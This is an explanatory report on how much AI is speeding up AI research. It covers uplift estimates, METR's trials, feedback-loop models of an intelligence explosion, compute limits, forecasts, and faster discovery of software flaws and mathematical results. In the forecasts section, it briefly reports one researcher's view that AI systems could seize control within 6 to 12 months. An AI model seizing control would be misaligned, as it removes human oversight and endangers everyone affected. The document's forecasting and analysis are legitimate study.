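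Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance whether their choice is wrong, so a model that is better mainly when they are wrong helps only if they can tell when to follow its suggestions.

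### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial can directly measure how AI affects people's work. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They were about 20% slower with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the models were much weaker then and the developers had less practice with them. But the developers' misjudgement still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

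METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up considerably, but the trial could no longer measure the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part or left out certain tasks because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. If AI halves the time for half of all tasks and developers withhold exactly those tasks, a trial will find no effect.

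Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Suppose a developer works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all after two hours, when each would once have taken an hour. The trial would record each task as taking twice as long, even though the developer did three hours' work in two.

METR has looked for other ways to measure the speedup. Amy Deng, for example, examined 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code. Such records can give an upper bound on the time saved, but they include some work that, like Anthropic's 800 fixes, nobody would have done by hand.

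Surveys are easier to run, and the productivity gains they report have been rising fast. According to Todd, the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic suspected that many respondents hadn't thought the question through and that the true figure was somewhat lower.

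In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the staff survey, which had only 16 respondents. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on the survey because Claude had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Besides the small sample, METR objected to the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things. The March survey had a much larger sample, but that doesn't help if most people make the same mistake.

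### What a doubling of progress requires

Cotra approached the problem from the other end in November 2026, by asking how large the uplift must be if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Cotra splits the growth of effective compute into training compute and better methods, or software progress. Suppose software used to supply a share s of the growth. If training compute keeps growing as before and software progress becomes k times as fast, the overall pace is

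(1 − s) + s × k

times the old one. Setting this equal to 2 gives k = 1 + 1/s. For example, a company might have gained four doublings of effective compute a year, two from each source. To gain eight while training compute still supplies two, it needs six from software, which is three times as many as before. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

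Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, so its speed is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). If experimental compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by a factor equal to the square of the speed-up, or about 6 to 9. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 because the size of Anthropic's acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

The exact weights matter too. With the formula Tadepalli used, which weights labour slightly more than compute, the range is about 5 to 7. Kwa thought an uplift of only 3.5 might be enough to double the pace of research. The same formula gives 3.5 when applied to the overall pace, without setting aside the progress that comes from larger training runs.

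Cotra thinks that the uplift by autumn had to be higher still because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose each year's worth of software progress at the old pace makes the next improvements 10% harder, and growth in staff and experimental compute used to exactly offset this. After six months at three times the old pace, the company has made 18 months' worth of progress, so it is a year ahead of schedule and needs 10% more research input than its normal growth provides. If labour has to supply all of that, it must be 21% higher, and the required uplift rises from 9 to about 11. At 30% instead of 10%, the required uplift would be about 15. It also has to keep growing as long as the faster pace lasts. Cotra settled on roughly ten, with a wide margin.

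A tenfold uplift means that each researcher works ten times as fast, not that the company has ten times as many researchers. Having ten times as many would help less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, and some steps have to wait for others. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 in October. According to Brinsa, it comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate of ten could easily be off by a factor of two, and staff may have been thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most, so the match between the two figures is weaker evidence than it appears.

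### Why the spring estimates were so much lower

In the spring, Todd reported that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thought the true uplift was about 1.6, far below the four that Anthropic's staff reported. Todd calculated that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's formulas give almost the same answer, with software progress 1.26 times as fast and overall progress 1.13 to 1.18 times as fast.

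The two estimates differ because of their starting points, not the formula. Todd started from a discounted estimate of how much AI helps people and worked forwards, while Cotra assumed that AI had doubled the pace and worked backwards. Cotra's estimate depends mostly on the assumption that AI caused the doubling, which METR was unsure about. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and they called even that very unexpected.

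The table shows the uplift needed for several speed-ups, leaving out the further effect of ideas getting harder to find. If AI multiplies the overall pace by m, the required uplift is (1 + (m − 1)/s)².

| Speed-up due to AI | Uplift if software supplied half of progress | Uplift if it supplied two thirds | Basis for the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Todd's spring estimate |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | METR's estimate from all developers' models, if AI caused all of it |
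| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 | Lifland and colleagues |
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | Cotra's starting point |

Because of the squaring, a modest disagreement about the pace becomes a large one about researchers. Conversely, a large increase in code implies a much smaller increase in the pace. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is 4.4-fold after adjusting for wordiness, which is an uplift of 2.1 by Kwa's formula. Software progress is then about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times.

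The estimates also describe different months. Greenblatt's 1.6 was for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's researchers had better models by October. Greenblatt in effect divided the staff's estimate by 2.5. If the staff were exaggerating by the same factor in October, their estimate of 12 corresponds to a true uplift of about 4.8, which would make overall progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, close to the figure of Lifland and colleagues. There is no particular reason for the exaggeration to have stayed constant, but the calculation shows that a low estimate in spring and a higher one in autumn could both have been roughly right. Anthropic's own estimate fits in between. According to Mowshowitz, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks before METR's assessment became widely discussed, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

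All this assumes that faster progress came from more research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work well. If AI contributed less to the speed-up, such changes must explain more of it. Tadepalli suspects that extra compute for experiments also contributed, which would further lower the required uplift. If METR is right about AI's share, an uplift of four to six by October seems a better guess than ten, though it could be higher if ideas are getting harder to find.

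### Indicators that would measure it better

Several of these disagreements are about facts that AI companies could collect. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and of its effects. They recommend using the indicators together because each can mislead. New indicators are needed partly because the usual tests are becoming less informative. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

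Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially useful. In Kwa's model, the share of their time they now spend coding ranges from 17% to 83%, depending on how well code can replace other work. Software that records their activities could narrow this range and would also show how much time they spend checking AI's work, though employees might reasonably object to the monitoring. The wordiness of code is easier to measure. A company could have an AI delete every unneeded line from samples of code by people and by Claude, then compare how much is left.

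Companies could measure software progress directly by tracking how much compute they need to reach a fixed score. This wouldn't rely on anyone's opinion of their own productivity, but it couldn't show whether AI or people found the better methods.

Chan and colleagues suggest looking at how a company divides its compute. If AI is doing more of the research, a growing share should go to running models inside the company. They also suggest tracking compute's share of all research spending, which should rise as machines replace people. That indicator is harder to interpret, because the share also rises when chips become more expensive, as they did in early 2026. The number of researchers is also ambiguous. A company that has automated much of its research might need fewer people, or it might hire more because each is more productive.

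None of these would show whether AI has begun to choose the direction of research, where people still have the clearest advantage. Companies could record who proposed and who approved each large training run, and list the actions that AI may take without asking anyone. They could also track how often AI's code and analyses are wrong, and compare work that people checked closely with work they didn't. If errors increase as reviewers fall behind, researchers will have to spend time later fixing part of today's extra output.

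A company could also run its own trial by giving each new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others. Comparing whole teams would avoid the problem of people working on several tasks at once, and nobody could withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Anthropic already plans to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for research on more capable ones, and it could stagger access after that. However, teams share code and ideas, which could blur the comparison, and a few weeks may be too short to show whether teams did better research or were only more active.

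Companies are unlikely to publish how they use their compute, since rivals could learn from it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company that was automating its research much faster than the rest.

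## Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Knowing exactly how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers today wouldn't be enough to predict whether progress will keep accelerating. Better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, so progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. But progress also uses up the easiest ideas. If the remaining ones get harder to find quickly enough, the pace will level off or fall, even if the models keep improving.

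### Good's argument and its missing premise

The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
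4. Each new machine could design a better one in turn.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good left the fourth step implicit. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the first four steps can all be true without an explosion. Suppose each generation of machines does research twice as fast as the last, but each improvement takes three times as much work as the one before. Each generation then takes 50% longer to arrive than the previous one, so the machines keep improving, but more and more slowly.

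Full automation of AI research would cause an explosion only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people still treat full automation as enough by itself. Full automation isn't strictly necessary either, because AI that does only part of the research can set off the same feedback if it helps enough.

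### When each doubling comes sooner

In a simple model, AI does all of a company's AI research, and the company's stock of chips stays the same. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips and do twice as much research a month. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

After one such doubling of research, the software is 2^r times as efficient, so research goes 2^r times as fast. But the next doubling takes twice as much work, because the total is now twice as large. Compared with the doubling before, it therefore takes

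2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. If r is 1.3, each takes only 0.81 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | 1st doubling of research | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Gain in software efficiency after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 11 times |
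| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 32 times |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 91 times |

With r at 1.3, infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 64 months in the model. The first ten take 56 months, and all the rest fit into the remaining eight. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The infinity is a sign that some factor the model leaves out must become dominant before then, though progress could speed up enormously first.

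The model also assumes the company uses its gains only to run more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls this type of growth a labour explosion. Since the company could also make its AI researchers cleverer, the model is something of a lower bound.

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both were steady, gives an estimate of r, which is the same ratio as λ/β in the earlier model of compute slowdowns. Cunningham and colleagues take software efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, which puts r at exactly 1, the boundary between slowing down and speeding up. But the estimates of software progress they collected range from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to 10 times a year, for all methods together. Even if research effort did triple each year, r could be anywhere from 0.4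 to 2.1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

### The loop in measurable parts

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency may not double the amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three links and look for evidence on each. They measure each link's strength by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

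| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| More research effort leads to better methods | 1% more effort gives methods 1% more efficient |
| Better methods lead to more capable models | Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points |
| More capable models lead to more research effort | At most about 9% more effort for each ECI point |

The strength of the loop is the product of its links. Suppose methods become 1% more efficient, which raises a model's ECI score by 0.065 points. If each full point added 15% to research effort, effort would rise by about 1%. That would make methods another 1% more efficient, so the loop would just sustain itself. If each point added only 9%, effort would rise by about 0.6%, and the gain would shrink with each cycle.

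The 9% is a rough figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and people's work is only one part of research effort. They conclude that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over this period but was getting stronger.

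METR's assessment came out less than two months later. Davidson concludes from it that capability affects research labour much more strongly than he had thought, because labour rose so much on only about two years' worth of ECI progress. But the average gain per point may not have changed much. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 29 points a year, and in October Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 12-fold. Even if AI had given them no help a year earlier, the gain would average only about 9% per point. This calculation treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to one on the public ECI. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the newest models' progress, the true gain per point was higher.

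The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. If r is 2.1 instead of 1, the loop needs only about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. If r is 0.8, it needs about 19%. The value of r may also have fallen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests AI had become much more valuable for research, but also that research effort was growing much faster than the calibration assumes. If methods didn't improve correspondingly faster, the company was getting less progress per unit of effort.

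So the calibration is a good reason to doubt that the loop was self-sustaining in mid-2026, but a weak basis for predicting 2027. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

### What two other models add

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related condition using a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

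reproduction number = (possible gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / (how much harder the next step becomes)

For example, an improvement might make research 3% more productive if companies could use all of it, while making further progress 1% harder. If half the gain remains after review, testing and the training of the next model, the ratio of usable gain to added difficulty is 1.5, and improvements build on one another. If only a quarter remains, the ratio is 0.75 and their effects fade. A bottleneck in human review, like the one Anthropic has reported, can therefore weaken the feedback loop even if the models keep getting better.

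In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Progress can therefore be fast even when the number is below one, and a self-amplifying process can start too slowly for anyone to notice. METR's finding that Anthropic doubled its pace doesn't establish whether the company's number is above one. To find out, one would have to measure how much each generation of models helps to build the next, and how much harder the work is getting.

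The reproduction number can also fall as research advances. In one illustration, the difficulty term is 2 at the start of a research approach, 4 halfway to its limit and 10 at 80% of the way. If the usable gain stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5. It reaches 1 at 60% of the way to the limit, and improvements then stop amplifying one another unless somebody finds a new approach with more room to improve.

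Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together their number is 1.1. Engineers change jobs and companies train models on the outputs of rivals' models, so testing for self-sustaining acceleration one company at a time could be a mistake. Burtsev uses such numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, not to forecast dates.

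Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for feedback across several kinds of research and the economy to produce explosive growth. Better AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI and find that the strengths of the separate loops add up. If the strength were 0.6 for the research loop, 0.25 for the loop through purchases of training compute, and 0.2 for the loop through purchases of research compute, the total would be 1.05, enough for growth to accelerate even though no single loop was strong enough on its own.

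This widens the loop to include chips bought with AI earnings, which were previously treated as an outside input. The wider loop is easier to sustain but slower, because it requires building factories and power plants. It also depends on five more elasticities, and researchers have a reasonably good estimate of only one, the effect of training compute on capability. Cunningham and colleagues left the wider loop out of their calibration for simplicity and because it is slower, so an economy-wide acceleration could still be possible even if the research loop fell short.

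### Experiments need computing power

The simple model, in which twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, leaves out the fixed stock of chips they need to test their ideas. Whether that limit stops an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A careful researcher might learn as much from one well-chosen test as another learns from ten, but would still need chips to run that test.

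Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which Kwa used for code and other work. If the elasticity between labour and compute is above one, more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below one, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, unlimited labour can only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, but can raise it 16-fold at 0.8. A bottleneck can therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow a very large one.

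At an elasticity of exactly one, there is no ceiling. But with equal weights on labour and compute, which Cotra used to calculate the uplift, r must exceed 2 for software to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. At an r of 1.3, which is enough for an explosion in the simple model, the acceleration would die out.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

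But the leading models were also growing, so an experiment at a realistic scale needed more compute every year. Companies may have had to buy the extra compute whatever the price. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. The elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

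With an elasticity of 2.58, a software explosion is possible if r is above 1. If the elasticity is near zero, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case a constant number of human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the pay data came from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

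One reply to the objection is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts full-scale results, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. However, Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if small tests always need a thousandth of the compute. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

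Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Davidson thinks this counts against the most extreme view about compute limits, that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace, because Anthropic hasn't reached that speed. If Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments also grew faster, the doubling is weaker evidence even against the extreme view. METR's finding of no clear bottleneck covers only the next year.

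Fixed compute could also slow the improvement of training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best new methods apparently work only at large scale. If the largest training runs stopped growing, researchers might run out of methods that help at that size. But companies may have found methods for large models because they planned to build large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods suited to that stock.

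A company could test how well labour replaces compute by giving research teams random amounts of each, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest a cheaper version in which managers estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Each cycle takes time

Ord's objection is about how long each cycle of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. An improvement helps further research only after someone builds it into a working system, which takes months for a better pretraining method. Many models of an intelligence explosion omit this delay, so every gain in them takes effect at once.

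In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in which each doubling of computer speed takes less time than the last. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole infinite series takes four years.

If the generation time has a minimum, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the steps become. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and the total gain is tenfold after the first, then 100-fold, 10,000-fold and, after two years, 100-million-fold. The total gain is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many generations can arrive by then. Ord proves that infinite growth requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough, but does not require the gain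 in each generation to increase.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. AI might shorten these times considerably, but some minimum would remain.

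That rules out infinitely fast growth, but not a very large acceleration. Suppose, in the simple model with r at 1.3, that each doubling of research needs a new generation of models, which takes at least three months. The doublings would speed up for about four years, until they came every three months. From then on, software efficiency would grow 37-fold a year, compared with about threefold in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth speeds up from a human-speed exponential to a machine-speed one and eventually levels off.

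Danger also doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. Burtsev's model similarly limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, regardless of how much research a company does in the meantime.

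Ord's analysis also implies that the calibrations can't settle whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. An elasticity above one today is some evidence for an explosion, and a value below one is some evidence against it, but either could change later. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

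### Gains that stay in certain kinds of work

AI could also improve greatly at some tasks and hardly at all at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help make AI algorithms more efficient, from broad capabilities, which matter to the economy. The research loop depends only on the narrow ones. Algorithms and benchmark scores could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness for most other work grew at an ordinary pace.

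Ord argues that performance may stop improving on tasks that can't be scored automatically, because much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks that can. Even unlimited effective compute might not fix that. Similarly, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

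The bigger threat to the loop is a part of AI research that AI can't improve. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Some improvements are also limited. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI research could therefore accelerate for a while, then slow down once these gains are used up.

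Data could be a limit of this kind. Filtering the text used for pretraining seems to bring a one-time gain, and companies are only beginning to learn how to build better exercises for reinforcement learning. But AI could help build those exercises, so data might become less of a limit as models improve.

There are good replies to the objection as a whole. A system that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, turning a narrow gain into a broad one. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that because AI has progressed rapidly in fields with checkable answers, it could do the same in AI research. Much of AI research does have quick, automatic feedback, but the parts where people still have the clearest advantage, such as choosing a direction and designing useful tests, mostly don't,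 so mathematics is a less helpful example there.

On present evidence, a temporary spurt seems more plausible than an endless acceleration. A spurt requires AI to be very good at only some parts of research, which it already is. It could still be large and last for years, because nobody knows how much more improvement those parts can yield.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra starts from METR's findings that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI is now the main reason, and infers from them the roughly tenfold uplift discussed earlier. Cotra expects better models to make researchers faster still, so that the acceleration builds on itself.

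Cotra makes the conclusion conditional on this compounding and explains in the same essay how it could fail. As easy ideas run out, the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and hiring can't make up the difference because the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. Cotra's formula gives experiments and labour equal weight, so tripling the uplift would speed up software progress only about 1.7-fold.

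How much progress a year of compounding would bring depends on what one extrapolates. Lifland and colleagues considered a case in which AI sped up progress to 1.2 times its old pace in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. If the pace kept growing by the same factor, it would double in a year, reaching 3.4 times the old pace by November 2027. The 12 months from November 2026 would then bring about 2.5 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The part of the pace that AI adds rose faster, from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold in six months. If that part kept growing by the same factor, the pace would be nearly ten times the old one by November 2027, and the same 12 months would bring about four years' worth of progress.

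At about 15 ECI points a year, 2.5 years of progress is slightly more than the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. That would be extraordinary for a single year, but it isn't obviously enough for superintelligence. Four years' worth makes Cotra's conclusion easier to believe, but a small error in the figure for May would change that estimate a lot. If AI had added 0.35 to the pace in May instead of 0.2, the same method would give only about 2.5 years.

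Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of their own to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would prefer a workforce of only AI researchers to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, assuming AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027, or later if the speed-up in May was only 1.2-fold |
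| Straight-line trend in AI's skill at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each ECI point adds to the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods don't include the extra speed that further automation would bring. The straight-line trend assumes the current pace continues without further acceleration, and it still reaches the milestone in 2027. AI could therefore take over most AI research soon even if the loop isn't self-sustaining. But the methods aren't independent, since they rely heavily on METR's estimates or on Anthropic's own reports. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold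 by November. A surprise that big justifies revising the model and being cautious about its new dates.

The group also put the chance of AI outperforming top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects very rapid progress soon. Christiano thinks AI systems could seize control within 6 to 12 months.

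Other forecasts are slower. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though plausibly as early as 2027. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably not in 2026, and that he expected this to happen first with a model behind the frontier. He also gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to autonomously build its own successor. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. Both estimates came before the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so they are now probably too low.

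The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. An AI system that can train a successor may not be able to train a better one than people could, and a superhuman AI researcher may still be poor at work outside AI. Davidson separates when AI will fully automate its own research from whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He sees METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence for continued acceleration, which he thinks "could still go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it much faster than it is now.

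## What has sped up outside the AI companies

If AI is improving faster, people who use it should eventually make discoveries faster and produce more. METR's August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in public records from several fields. It counted every discovery, whether or not anybody had credited AI, to avoid relying on companies' announcements and to include work in which people used AI without saying so. METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, mathematics had probably sped up, and improvements to algorithms mostly hadn't. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR thinks some mistakes probably remain.

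### Software vulnerabilities

Public catalogues list known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 new entries in 2025 and 39 from January to 5 August 2026. The fourth column of the table scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
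|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI clearly contributed to the rise for OpenSSL and cURL, where most of the additional entries are linked to it. Credits to AI account for little of the rise for Firefox and Microsoft, but they probably miss a good deal of AI use, since Microsoft told customers in July that AI was helping defenders find more flaws.

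The counts overstate how much security has changed. Severe flaws generally increased less than minor ones, and known exploited flaws have risen much more slowly than the total. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that new entries rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while known exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so that gap may still close.

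The surge could also be temporary. Many of these flaws had presumably been in the code for years, and a better tool finds the easier ones quickly. Once those are gone, discoveries should slow unless the tools keep improving or programmers add new flaws as fast as the tools find them.

### Mathematics before and after the summer

Progress in mathematics is harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, where mathematicians post their papers, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but a paper may contain very little. Lists of open problems are a stricter test. Mathematicians resolved 13 problems on Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months or so after Green last revised the list, people and AI systems resolved two more and half of a third. At the old rate, three resolutions in eight months would happen by chance about one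 time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of a speed-up. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no speed-up, and AI had solved none of the problems.

There was little sign of a change before 2026. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined about 70,000 papers and found that the number of theorems per paper stayed flat through 2025. Brand also had an AI model check 4,800 proofs and found that errors, including simple algebra mistakes that an author could have asked AI to catch, were if anything more common in 2025 than before.

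Results from autumn 2026 are much stronger evidence than anything METR had in August. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

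In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The other half, the "mass gap", is still open. Linford reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the proof.

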